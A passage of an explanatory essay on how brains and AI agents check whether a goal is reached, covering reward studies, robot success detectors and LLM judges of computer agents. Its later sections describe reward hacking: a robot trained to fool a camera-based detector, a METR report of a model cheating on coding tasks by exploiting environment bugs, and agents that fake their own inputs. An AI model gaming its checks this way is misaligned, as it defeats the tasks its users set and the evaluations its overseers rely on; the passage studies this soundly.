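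The rest of the system also has to interpret the comparator's output. In *A match does not make a sense*, Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius argue that a match can produce at most a category, such as "self-produced", or a representation that two signals are equal. Neither amounts to representing that *my action caused that event*. They are concerned with infants and robots in particular. Three-month-olds look differently at live video of their own legs than at a distorted version, and babies with a limb tied to a mobile move more when the mobile moves with them. Researchers have taken both as early signs of a sense of agency. But a baby could detect that the mobile moves when she kicks without any idea that she is the cause. Adults probably do have that idea, and may apply it so readily that an experimenter attributes it to the comparator. If the goal is to earn a pass rather than just get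 one, whether the person has succeeded depends on this further condition, that their own action caused the result.

### Turning an arbitrary picture into a reward

Experiments on reward test whether reaching a goal affects people as food or money does, even if the goal is worthless in itself. They don't address who caused what.

A burger is more rewarding to someone who is hungry. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) describes a theory that explains this by treating reward as a reduction in the distance between the body's current state and a *setpoint*, the state it needs. If a woman is 600 calories short of her setpoint, a 500-calorie burger shrinks the gap by 500. If her friend is only 100 short, the same burger takes him 400 past his setpoint, so his gap grows by 300. Other researchers have extended the idea to *cognitive setpoints*, which are goals that people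 adopt, such as a target time for a marathon. In a 2019 review, Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield likewise proposed that animals track their current and desired states and try to reduce the distance between them.

Like a thermostat, this comparison needs a single scale for both states, such as calories or minutes. It is less clear what the distance would be for a goal such as finding a particular picture on the screen.

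People can still learn from such goals. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (2021), McDougle, Ballard and colleagues used abstract fractal images as outcomes and told participants which ones counted as goals. An earlier version, *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals* (2020), specifies that participants saw each of these images only once, so the images had no time to acquire value through association with anything pleasant. They still served as a substitute for rewards and produced reward-like signals in brain circuits that use dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain, suggested that executive control may help shape those signals.

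Setting up a reward in this way has a drawback, which Molinaro and Collins (2026) measured in six experiments in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*. In the first experiment, people learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer earned "+1". In others, each trial began with two fractals, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal", and the goal fractal appeared after a correct answer. Participants then pressed another key to collect it, so the experimenters could see whether they had recognised it.

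The 54 people in the analysis learned better from points than from goal images, even when the goal image stayed the same for the whole block. As the number of different pairs in a block rose from one to four, they learned steadily less well, although each trial involved only one pair and the labels were visible. They distinguished desirable from undesirable outcomes about equally well with goals and points, averaging 3.86 and 3.78 respectively on a measure where 0 is chance. So these people could check success almost without error, but having to check it still reduced how much they learned from the result.

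Molinaro and Collins think that people first hold the goal in working memory, then gradually replace it with a *compressed reward function*, the shortest rule that identifies a success, such as "the purple one". In their account, the rule then moves into long-term memory, which frees working memory for learning. The first experiment doesn't establish this, because people also have more chances to confuse the images in a block that has more of them.

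Each block in the second experiment had eight figures, four of them goals, and the blocks differed only in what the goals had in common. The figures varied in shape, colour and whether they were full or empty. In an easy block, one feature identified the goals, which might be all the full figures. In a hard block, the goals might be a full orange diamond, a full green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle.

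The hard rule resembles the problem of Ana and Ben. Each figure can be coded as three digits that show whether it is full, whether it is orange and whether it is a diamond, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The goals are (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,0,1) and (0,1,0), which are all the figures with an odd number of 1s. Any two goals differ on exactly two features, and swapping one of those features between them produces two figures that aren't goals. By the argument about equal totals, no single template can accept two of the goals and reject all the other figures, whatever its weights, so a person who relied on templates would need four. In the easy block, one template that ignores shape and colour is enough.

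The 51 participants in the analysis learned better in the easy blocks, probably by between 3 and 13 percentage points. They were also much better at recognising the goals there, which could explain the difference in learning. But Molinaro and Collins found that the people whose recognition suffered most weren't the ones whose learning suffered most, and that the difference in learning remained after controlling for errors in collecting. In a further experiment, repeating the goal images more often within a block didn't help. In another, learning was worse when an image that had been a goal on one trial could be a nongoal on the next.

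This is good evidence that the structure of a goal affects how much effort it takes to check, apart from how often a person has seen that goal. It doesn't favour templates over rules, because the easy goal is simpler on either account. The rule "it is full" is shorter than the rule "it has an odd number of these three features".

People who collected goals faster also learned better, which fits the idea that an automatic check leaves more capacity for learning. The researchers point out that this is only a correlation and that better learning could cause faster collecting, since someone who knows the right key can expect the goal to appear. All the participants were university students, and 20 of the 71 in the second experiment didn't meet the criteria for inclusion.

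### Value signals that follow the goal

In those experiments, each trial offered one right image and one wrong one. Lighting a fire is more like eating pizza, because many different things can satisfy the goal.

*How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* (Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino, 2021) reports a study of how the brain's response to an object changes with a person's goal. According to Medical Xpress' *Value and neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, participants first rated how useful each of 120 items would be for starting a fire and for anchoring a boat. A wooden chair, for example, burns well but makes a poor anchor. A metal chair looks similar but won't burn, and a safe is useless for a fire but might hold a boat. The next day, participants lay in a brain scanner and imagined using single items for one of the goals, or chose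 between two items.

Participants' choices followed the usefulness they had reported for the current goal and were unrelated to usefulness for the other. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area researchers often associate with value, also followed usefulness for the current goal. Castegnetti and colleagues then tested whether similarly useful items produced similar patterns of activity. In parts of the prefrontal cortex they did, so the same chair produced a different pattern when the goal changed. Patterns in sensory areas didn't reorganise in this way.

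The researchers also trained a program to tell useful items from useless ones using brain activity recorded under one goal, then tested it on activity recorded under the other. It worked for the ventromedial area, but there was no evidence that it worked for two other prefrontal areas. Part of the activity in the ventromedial area seems to represent whether an item is useful for the person's current goal, whatever that goal is.

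Value signals can favour the worst option when the goal is to choose it. In four studies, *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* had people choose either the best or the worst item in a set. How quickly they decided depended on how well the options suited the instruction, not on how rewarding they were. Activity in the brain's value network likewise reflected how much better the chosen item suited the instruction than the others did, not how much more rewarding it was, though it also reflected how rewarding the set was overall.

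The test of changing the goal looks for a signal that keeps its meaning when the goal changes. Such a signal resembles the "yes" that a mapping delivers to a comparator. But usefulness is a judgement about means, made in advance. The people in the scanner did not actually light a fire, so the results concern how people choose a way to reach a goal more than how they find out that they have reached it. The results also don't show how people arrive at the judgement of usefulness, because by the time the prefrontal cortex represents the safe as useful, some other process has worked out that safes are heavy and that heavy things hold boats in place.

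### Which comparison produced the signal?

A reward signal at the moment of success seems like the ideal place to look for the comparator. The model that Molinaro and Collins fitted to their data shows why it is a poor guide. A learner in that model makes two comparisons. She first checks the image on the screen against the goal, which gives a reward of 1 for a goal and 0 for anything else. She then compares the reward with the value she expected:

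- Error = reward − expected value
- New value = expected value + learning rate × error

With three keys to choose from, the expected value starts at 1/3, so the first success produces an error of about 0.67. If the learning rate is 0.3, the value rises to 0.53. Once the value reaches 0.9, a success produces an error of only 0.1. The image fits the goal equally well both times, but the later error is less than a sixth of the first.

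Researchers usually link dopamine to errors of this second kind. That subtraction is a same-format comparison, because the reward and the expected reward are numbers on one scale, but it doesn't involve the image. The result of the first comparison enters the subtraction only as a 1 or a 0. The later signal would be the same whether the learner got the 1 by matching the fractal to a remembered picture, by recalling that she wanted "the purple one", or by recognising something she can't describe.

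Finding where the brain keeps a goal also doesn't show how the goal is compared with what the senses report. In *The representation of abstract goals in working memory*, people held both a goal and a specific stimulus in mind, then changed the stimulus as the goal required. Patterns of brain activity that reflected the structure of the goals appeared first at the front of the brain and later towards the back, where patterns for the stimulus were already present. This overlap doesn't establish that the goal moved there to be compared with the stimulus, because one region can hold information in different formats, and separate regions can use the same format.

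Behaviour can narrow the possibilities further. Molinaro and Collins suggest testing how people value outcomes they haven't seen before. After a block where all the goals were full squares and triangles, an experimenter could show a full circle. Someone who had stored pictures of the four goals would find no exact match, whereas someone who had learned "full" would treat the circle as a success.

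Even that test would show what the person's representation covers but not its format, because a coarse template that specifies only "full" matches the same figures as the sentence "it is full". To tell the two formats apart, an experimenter could have people collect goals while holding a visual pattern in mind, and again while repeating a string of words. If the pattern slowed them more than the words did, they were probably checking with something like a picture. The two extra tasks would first have to be equally hard when people did each one by itself.

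## How do artificial agents check whether a goal has been reached?

An artificial agent can't check whether it has reached a goal until somebody has written or trained the part that does the checking. Engineers therefore have to choose the format the check uses, which psychologists have to infer from behaviour when they study people.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, by collecting reward for a single task. If a robot has learned to put mugs in a cupboard and its owner now wants them on the table, it needs a new reward function and more training. In *goal-conditioned reinforcement learning*, the policy and the reward function both take a goal as input along with the current state, so the owner can change the goal and keep the same policy and reward function.

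*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines an agent's goal as a pair (*z*, *R*). *z* is a compact representation of the goal, such as three coordinates or a sentence, and *R* is a *goal-achievement function*, which measures progress towards the goal or indicates success.

Most psychological definitions of a goal cover only *z*. This definition adds *R*, so two robots with the same instruction can have different goals. Suppose both are told "mug in cupboard", but one robot's function returns 1 when the mug is inside the cupboard and the other's returns 1 when the mug is within 5 centimetres of the door. The second robot can succeed by leaving the mug on the worktop. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare *R* with what the owner wanted.

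Colas and colleagues trace the idea of one agent with many goals to Leslie Kaelbling's 1993 work. In 2011 the Horde system used shared experience to learn a separate estimate of future reward for each goal. In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues replaced the separate estimates with one network that took the goal as an input. In 2017 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues used *hindsight* learning, in which an agent treats a failed attempt as a success at whatever it did achieve. For example, if a robot drops a mug at the end of the worktop, it learns how to put a mug there. This is easy when goals are coordinates, because the mug's final position is already a possible goal. When goals are sentences, the agent first needs a description of where the mug ended up.

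### Measuring a distance to the goal

Suppose the robot's task is to put a clean mug in the kitchen cupboard. Any clean mug will do, on either shelf and either way up, as long as the robot lets go of it.

The simplest check compares the mug's coordinates with those of the goal. The goal is a point in the middle of the lower shelf, and a tracking system reports the mug's position. If *D* is the distance between them, the reward can be −*D*, which rises as the mug gets closer, or it can be 1 when *D* is below some threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the upper shelf is 30 centimetres above the target. A mug there is inside the cupboard, but it is further from the target than a mug the robot is holding 20 centimetres away, just outside the open door. Any threshold that accepts the mug on the upper shelf therefore also accepts the one outside. Giving each coordinate a range would fix this, because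 a cupboard is roughly a box, but the coordinates still don't show whether the mug is clean.

A robot can be given its goal as an image. The owner photographs a mug in the cupboard, and the robot compares later photographs from the same camera with that one, pixel by pixel. Suppose each photograph has 10,000 pixels with a brightness from 0 to 255, and the mug covers 400 of them and differs from the shelf behind it by 100. If the mug is missing, the total difference is 400 × 100 = 40,000. If the mug is there but someone has opened the blinds and made every pixel brighter by 30, the difference is 10,000 × 30 = 300,000, so the empty cupboard would count as closer to the goal.

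A *learned embedding* is meant to avoid this. A neural network compresses each photograph into a short list of numbers, and the check measures the distance between the two lists. Engineers often train the network to rebuild the photograph from its list, which rewards it for keeping whatever affects many pixels. The mug covers only 4 percent of them, so the list may include information about the blinds but not the mug. This is a same-format comparison, but the numbers are unlabeled, so a small distance doesn't show what the two photographs have in common.

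Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, argue that an agent has to express its goal and the result of its action in a common "reference frame". A robot that wants a sandwich, for example, has to be able to detect that it has one. They propose learning two projections into a shared space, *h*, which turns the agent's context into a goal, and *f*, which turns its action into an outcome:

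reward = −(distance between *h*(context) and *f*(action))² + a term for the context + a term for the action

It has been proved that any reward function can take this form, so knowing that a check fits the form doesn't help us understand how the check works. The method also learns from rewards, so the robot must already receive some signal when the mug is in the cupboard.

Rolf and Asada don't count "improve as much as possible" as a goal, because no particular result would complete it. Colas and colleagues do allow goals that consist only of weights on several objectives, such as speed and quiet. An agent can pursue a goal of this kind, but it can't check whether it has succeeded because no particular result counts as success.

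### Asking for a verdict

A classifier can check for success without a target to measure from. Engineers train a network on photographs of successes and failures to sort new photographs into the two groups. Because the examples define the goal only implicitly, the network may learn a different rule that also fits them. If the robot's arm was out of view in every photograph of a success and in view in every photograph of a failure, the network could sort them perfectly by detecting the arm. It would then wrongly classify a mug in the sink as a success once the robot had moved away.

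Training a separate classifier for every goal would take a lot of work, so some researchers trained a single classifier that also takes a sentence describing the goal as input. Colas and colleagues describe others who trained a generator to turn the sentence into one specific target that satisfies it, and then measured the distance to that target. This method uses a template again, but the agent can generate another one for the same sentence.

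A *vision-language model* is trained on large collections of images and text, and can answer questions about a recording. The owner asks whether there is a clean mug in the cupboard, and the model outputs yes or no. The answer can be yes even if the mug is new to the model and nobody specified a shelf. But the camera may not show a coffee stain inside the mug, or whether the gripper has let go of the handle.

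The owner could also write the goal as a program that returns "true" if some mug is inside the cupboard, is clean, and is not in the gripper. As with the expressions that Abel and Ho discuss, the program specifies how the conditions combine, but detectors must determine whether each one holds. In a simulator or on a computer, the program can often read this from stored data. In a kitchen, checking whether the mug is clean requires one of the other methods above. The program also fails if its author forgot a condition or made one too narrow, such as by naming the blue mug when any mug would do.

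### How often are robot detectors wrong?

A success detector can make two kinds of mistake. Its *false acceptance rate* is the share of failed attempts that it calls successes, and its *false rejection rate* is the share of successes that it calls failures. *Balanced accuracy* is 100 percent minus the average of the two, so guessing gives 50 percent.

Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, tested 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts by robot arms, from 14 public collections. The tasks included kitchen chores, moving objects between bins and assembling parts. The labels came from the original collections, often from a person who ran or reviewed the attempt, though in two collections a simulator decided. The best detector, the general-purpose model Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 77 percent, so its two error rates averaged 23 percent. (The panel left out the strongest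 models of 2026, which might do better.)

Results varied widely around the average. Gemini reached 90 percent on a collection in which people had staged the mistakes, but only 60 percent on assembly tasks, where no detector did better. When Navasardyan and colleagues reviewed the errors, they found that the models seemed to notice when a robot had moved the wrong object but miss cases where its gripper had closed on nothing. A model like this could probably tell that the mug had moved to the cupboard, but it would be less reliable at telling whether the robot had let go.

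They also found that the models tended to accept unclear cases. Gemini accepted 18 of 30 failures as successes in the main test and 13 in another run. In one recording, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl is empty in every later frame, but another model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside it.

Five models trained specifically to detect failures all scored below the general models they came from, although two almost tied. One of the five, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6 percent, but 79.7 percent of the attempts in that test were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored almost as well. On a balanced sample of 60 attempts, it rejected all 30 failures but also 28 of the 30 successes.

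Training worked better in Josef Chen's *RoboJev* (2026), at least on familiar equipment. His detector learned from 52,598 records and judges an attempt from ten frames, plus any final frames from other cameras. It reached 95.2 percent balanced accuracy on 268 new attempts by the same model of robot. On 459 attempts from unfamiliar laboratories or robots, it scored a random success higher than a random failure 89 percent of the time. The model it was trained from did so 90 percent of the time on the same attempts, so the extra training seems to have taught the detector more about one robot than about success in general.

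### How often are judges of computer agents wrong?

Agents that use phones and computers are easier to record than robots, and their tasks have the same difficulty with goals that many situations satisfy. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 attempts at tasks in 68 Android apps. People labelled 492 of them as successes and 439 as failures. The researchers then tested six ways of prompting a judge, each with five models. These are some of the error rates, worked out from their published precision and recall:

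| Judge | Main input | Model | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | Up to 48 screenshots | Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 4% |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots | GPT-5-mini | 15% | 4% |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40% | 2% |
| AndroidArena | Text of the interface | GPT-5-mini | 12% | 11% |
| A3 | Screenshots, one sub-goal at a time | GPT-5-mini | 6% | 36% |

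The simple baseline was the most accurate overall, at 90.9 percent. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.4 percent of attempts before they discussed their differences, so some of the baseline's errors may be on attempts that people also find unclear.

False acceptances matter more when successes are rare, as with the mapping that mistook other meals for pizza. One agent succeeded in 13.7 percent of its attempts at a set of tasks called AndroidWorld. If the best judge had its usual error rates on those attempts, about half of the ones it accepted would be failures.

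Wang and colleagues looked at the cases that nearly every prompting method got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, most were successes that the judges rejected. The judges often relied on the last screenshot when the agent had finished earlier, or didn't recognise an unfamiliar way of succeeding. With Qwen, most were failures that the judges accepted. The agent had done only part of the task or had ignored a condition, such as that a car park had to be the *nearest* one.

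For web tasks, the results depend heavily on the benchmark and the judge. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), no language-model judge had a precision above 70 percent, so at least 30 percent of the attempts each judge accepted were failures according to experts. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a recall of 55.9 percent, so they rejected about 44 percent of real successes, often over differences that didn't matter.

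*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer judges against the same kind of expert labels. Language models that write out their judgements had a precision of 77 to 89 percent but rejected 35 to 65 percent of successes. Kev-4B, one of the quicker decision models that the paper considers as replacements, rejected only 12 percent of successes, but its precision was 65.3 percent. Much of the difference between the newer judges and the old ones depends on how sure a judge must be before it accepts that a goal has been reached, and a threshold that suits one use may not suit another.

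The lowest reported false acceptance rates for web agents come from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). It reports rates of 1 to 8 percent for its Universal Verifier, against at least 45 percent for an older judge called WebVoyager and at least 22 percent for another called WebJudge. The Universal Verifier writes criteria before it sees the attempt, finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and then scores the criteria. Rosset and colleagues credit this design, but they also list a newer model for their system than for the other two, which may account for some of the gap. They refined the design over 32 experiments, scoring it against human judgements each time, so it could perform worse on unfamiliar tasks.

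### Screenshots, text and stored data

A judge can't detect a failure that leaves no trace in what it receives. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) demonstrates this with 400 attempts by a simulated customer support agent. Mohammadi inserted a fault into correct attempts, sometimes without changing the agent's final reply. When the reply was unchanged, a judge that received only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34 to 76 percent of the faulty attempts, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the correct versions equally often because their text was identical. When the judge received every step and an instruction to check each one, it distinguished faulty attempts from correct ones without error.

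It is less clear whether screenshots or text are better. In *AgentRewardBench*, judges given only screenshots were more often right when they judged an attempt successful, but judges given only a text description of the page recognised more of the successes. Wang and colleagues found that adding the text of the interface to three screenshots made almost no difference. The sharpness of the screenshots mattered more. With GPT-5-mini, 16 screenshots at a quarter of the original resolution gave 91.2 percent accuracy, while 192 screenshots at a sixty-fourth of it gave 86.6 percent for about the same cost.

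Navasardyan and colleagues found something similar for robots when they had a model choose the part of the picture that would settle the outcome and cropped out the rest. Cropping raised Gemini's balanced accuracy by 2.3 points, correcting 223 errors and introducing 160 new ones. Their results don't show whether video works better than still pictures. Gemini did slightly better than its average on the two collections that provide only the first and last frames, but those collections also differ from the others in their robots and tasks.

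Sometimes the evidence missing from a check comes from a sense other than vision. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined simulated attempts that a robot had wrongly recorded as successes. Data from the robot's joints revealed nearly all the failures to transfer an object, but only some of the failures to insert one. Detecting insertion failures also required vision.

On a computer, a check can read the data behind the screen. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two checks with human verdicts on 120 desktop tasks. A hand-written program that read the application's state matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and a language-model judge did so on 95. Many of the agents' mistakes were tiny on the screen, such as typing two items into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. The rule-based checks in *AgentRewardBench* did much worse than these programs, so reading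 stored data isn't enough by itself. The program also has to accept the different ways an agent can succeed.

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes a failure that only stored data can reveal. An agent emails a presentation to the group its user named, and the record of its actions looks routine. But the group includes an address outside the company, which the judge can discover only by looking up the members. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) concludes more generally that a judge must be able to look for evidence that isn't in the text it is given.

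Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a judge that does this. It looks around the app, writes a list of requirements, and then chooses what to inspect, such as a new screenshot or a saved file. For AndroidWorld and a set of desktop tasks called OSWorld, the false acceptance rates were as follows:

| Check | AndroidWorld | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model judging the recording | 15.4% | 27.9% |
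| Checking program written by a model | 16.9% | 25.9% |
| VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% |

However, VeriCUA gave no verdict on 22 percent of the OSWorld attempts. If those count as rejections, it rejected 29 percent of the successes, against 25 percent for the vision-language model. The correct answers in this test came from the benchmarks' own programs, not from people. Those programs also read stored data, so the test may favour a judge that does the same. On AndroidWorld, at least, Wang and colleagues found that the benchmark's program agreed with human labels 94.6 percent of the time.

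Mistakes in a check also affect what an agent learns from it. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent four times, changing only the source of its rewards. Its success rate on the easier tasks was 54.6 percent when AndroidWorld's own program supplied the rewards, and between 39.9 and 45.4 percent when one of three language-model judges did. The comparison favours the program because the same program measured the final results.

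### Has the format problem gone away?

The owner can ask a vision-language model about the mug in a sentence, without supplying a picture, a formula or a coordinate. If she would rather have no mugs in the cupboard, she changes the sentence. This makes the goal easier to change than it is with a photograph or a classifier built for one task.

But the model still has to relate the pixels to the words, and it seems to do so better for some words than for others. If it could translate any recording into the terms of any goal, it should fail mainly when the recording lacks the evidence. In one case from Navasardyan and colleagues, a model received three views of a robot reaching for some grapes. The grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one angle, but the other two views showed them on the table. The model answered "success" even though it had evidence that the robot had failed.

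The two SPA-Bench rows in the table of phone judges are better evidence that the problem has moved into the judging model. With the same method and attempts, changing the model raised the false acceptance rate from 15 to 40 percent. In effect, the second model had a looser standard for success. That standard depended on the numbers inside the model, which don't form a rule that a person can read, and it couldn't be found in the wording of the goal.

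Asking the model to explain itself helps only a little. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of one model's reasoning and found that it often identified the right uncertainty, such as whether a toy was in a drawer or only at its edge, but then answered "success" without resolving it. They read only a small share of the errors and followed no fixed procedure, but the invented apple is enough to show that an explanation can describe a check that didn't happen.

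A written list of requirements makes more of the checking visible. VeriCUA marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown and links it to an observation. The agent's own claim to have finished doesn't count as proof. For the mug, the requirement that it be in the cupboard might be marked unknown because no picture shows the inside of the cupboard. The owner could see what was missing and add another camera. She can also correct mistakes in the list itself. Rosset and colleagues found that models often invent requirements the user never asked for, and that they shape the list to fit the agent's behaviour if they write it after seeing what the agent did.

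Still, a list only divides the question into smaller ones. When a requirement depends on what a picture shows, a trained model has to check it, and the model's output for "is this mug clean?" is no easier to inspect than its output for the original question. Some requirements are also unclear however they are written. If someone asks an agent to book a table through one website and it uses another, Rosset and colleagues assume that most users would be satisfied but some wouldn't.

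People can't describe how they recognise a clean mug either, and researchers use their labels as the standard, so a hidden mapping isn't a sufficient reason to reject a judge. But we have a better idea of where people go wrong. Someone who can see that a mug is in a cupboard can usually also see whether a hand is still holding it. For the detectors in FailBench, skill at the first kind of question was a poor guide to skill at the second, and Chen's results show that skill with one robot doesn't guarantee skill with another.

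The owner would therefore have to test the judge in her own kitchen. She could show it the same recording twice, once with the goal and once with its opposite. If it answers "yes" both times, she knows it has made a mistake without labeling anything. She could also stage 100 failures and count how many it accepts. If it accepts 15, its false acceptance rate for failures of that kind is probably between 9 and 23 percent. The rate for real failures could be higher, because a mug deliberately left on the worktop is easier to notice than one still hanging from the gripper by its handle.

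## What if the check passes and the goal is not met?

Suppose the owner tests a new detector in her kitchen and it does well. It accepts 90 percent of the robot's successful attempts to put the mug away and only 5 percent of the failures. As with the phone agents, how far she can trust an acceptance still depends on how often the robot succeeds. For 1,000 attempts, the figures are:

| Robot's success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Share of accepted attempts that are real |
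|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 67% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | about 50 of 990 | 15% |

Letting the robot keep trying until the detector accepts doesn't help if the attempts are independent. At a 1 percent success rate, the first accepted attempt is still a real success only 15 percent of the time. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this point in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* about programs that language models write and automatic tests check. Trying again can't lower the chance that a test passes a wrong program, so accuracy has a ceiling however many attempts the model gets.

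An acceptance is also more likely to be wrong if it comes only after many attempts. If the detector accepts half of the robot's attempts, about 5 percent of the accepted ones are failures. If it accepts one in ten, 47 percent are. If it accepts only one in twenty, the robot may never have succeeded, because the detector would accept that many even if every attempt failed. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same pattern for answers to mathematical problems.

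So far the detector's mistakes have happened by chance. They become much more common if the robot searches for whatever the detector accepts. Suppose that in all 50 or so accepted failures, the robot left the mug on the worktop in front of the open cupboard, and the camera angle made it look as if it were inside. If the detector accepts this every time and the robot is trained on the detector's output, the robot gets a reward whenever it leaves the mug there, but only 90 percent of the time when it puts the mug away. Even a robot that could put mugs away perfectly would get more reward by leaving them on the worktop. By the end of training, the detector might accept every attempt even though the robot never puts the mug away.

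The detector is the same, but training changed which failures the robot makes, and the 5 percent figure was an average over the failures it made before. This can happen without the robot having any idea of deceiving anyone.

### One set of attempts, three scores

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had trouble scoring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for a related reason. It wanted to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the model attempts more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

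METR found that the model often cheated, meaning that it exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task didn't allow. The result depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
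| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest and lowest estimates come from the same attempts, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest because the satisfaction conditions differ. A cheating attempt can meet the goal of improving the score by any means, but not the goal of solving the task within the rules. Similarly, the student whose professor gave everyone an A didn't earn his pass.

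METR's usual method seems right for judging whether the model did the task as set, but less clearly right for judging what the model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. The method also depends on catching the cheating, since undetected cheating would count as a success. Excluding the cheating attempts instead left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

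METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model's software and research skills weren't significantly beyond the state of the art. (OpenAI had to approve the post before METR published it. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

### A strawberry, or the sight of one?

A *goal about the world* is met when the world is a certain way, such as when a mug is in the cupboard. A *goal about observations* is met when the agent's senses or instruments deliver a certain result. A thermostat has a goal about observations, so a lamp next to its sensor satisfies it, even if the room is cold. The owner wants the room itself to be warm, which is a goal about the world. If the robot can only produce the right camera image by putting a mug in the cupboard, both goals lead to the same behaviour,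 as with the mouse and the cheese.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study what happens when an agent can pass the check without meeting the goal. They give four kinds of theoretical agent a "delusion box", which lets an agent control its own inputs. The box undermines the goals of three of them, which seek reward, a set goal and correct predictions. Only the agent that seeks knowledge behaves as expected, presumably because it learns nothing new from inputs it has written itself.

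*Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (Yudkowsky, 2016), an article on the AI safety reference site Arbital, illustrates the problem with an AI that is meant to bring strawberries. A teacher puts various objects in front of the AI's webcam and labels each one as a strawberry or not. The AI receives only pixels. The teacher means the label to apply to the object that *caused* the pixels, but the AI might learn to apply it to the pixels themselves. It could then achieve the goal it learned by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam.

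Showing the system more examples, including pictures and plastic strawberries labelled "no", deals only with the fakes the teacher recognises. Each label also comes at the end of a chain of causes, as Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* points out. A strawberry grows on a farm, somebody puts it on a pedestal, and a second person looks at it, decides that it is a strawberry and presses a button. The data record the button press, although the people mean to label the strawberry.

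Suppose the second person mislabels 10 of 1,000 examples, because a plastic strawberry fools her or her finger slips. The concept "there is a strawberry on the pedestal" fits 990 of the labels, while "something makes her press the button" fits all 1,000. With 100,000 examples and the same error rate, the first concept fails to fit 1,000 labels and the second still fits them all. So more examples of this kind strengthen the case for the wrong concept.

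A learner that prefers simple concepts may start with the right concept and later switch to a wrong one. Suppose it chooses the concept that takes the fewest bits to write down, including any exceptions. If one label in 100 is an exception to the strawberry concept, recording the exceptions takes about 0.08 bits per example. If describing the person and her button takes 200 bits more than describing a strawberry, the learner will choose the strawberry for roughly the first 2,500 examples and the button after that. The 200 is made up, but with enough examples the exceptions will take up more bits than any fixed difference in description length, provided the longer concept predicts every mistake.

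Perfect labels wouldn't distinguish the two concepts either, because both would fit every example. The concepts differ only when she is wrong about the strawberry or the button goes down without her pressing it, and in those cases the label matches the button. A third person could check her labels, but then the concept that fits best would be whatever satisfies that person.

In *Goal-concept identification* (2016), Yudkowsky assumes that people have a good enough idea of what they mean by "strawberry", provided nobody is trying to fool them. He asks how to pass that idea on to a machine that may find ways to fool them. In the page's discussion on Arbital, one reader objects that it is hard to think about this without at least a rough model of the whole system. The reply grants that a goal is harder to separate out in a neural network trained by reinforcement. The mug robot, for instance,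 may not represent mugs or camera images as its goal, and may only have habits that the detector rewarded. But the owner has the same problem if those habits leave her mug on the worktop.

### Goals about causes

One proposed remedy is to define the goal in terms of causes in the agent's own model of the world. In such a model, a strawberry is a hidden state that helps to produce the image, and the image helps to produce the button press. The goal refers to the strawberry, and the image is only evidence for it. An agent like this has no reason to hold up a picture of a strawberry, because it knows that it put the picture there and that the image is therefore no longer evidence about strawberries.

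The difficulty is attaching the goal to the right cause of the reward. Arbital's *Environmental goals* turns this into a toy problem in which someone wants an apricot on a plate. Several hidden variables describe the environment, and the first is 1 if there is an apricot on the plate and 0 if there isn't. In training, the agent can affect only some of the variables, and its reward always equals the first one. Afterwards it can take a wider range of actions, some of which produce the reward more easily without an apricot. A solution would be a training method that, without switching off the agent's learning, keeps it pursuing the apricot and getting better at it as its range of actions grows.

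The Arbital pages consider several ways to do this, and each has a weakness:

- The designers could forbid any concept that involves the person or her button. But the agent's concept of a strawberry might grow more and more complicated until it included whatever properties make her *think* something is a strawberry. They could perhaps cap its complexity once it works well.
- The agent could ask what the people meant. This has to happen in words or described cases, because an experiment gives the wrong answer. If the agent presses the button itself to see whether that counts, the button registers a "yes".
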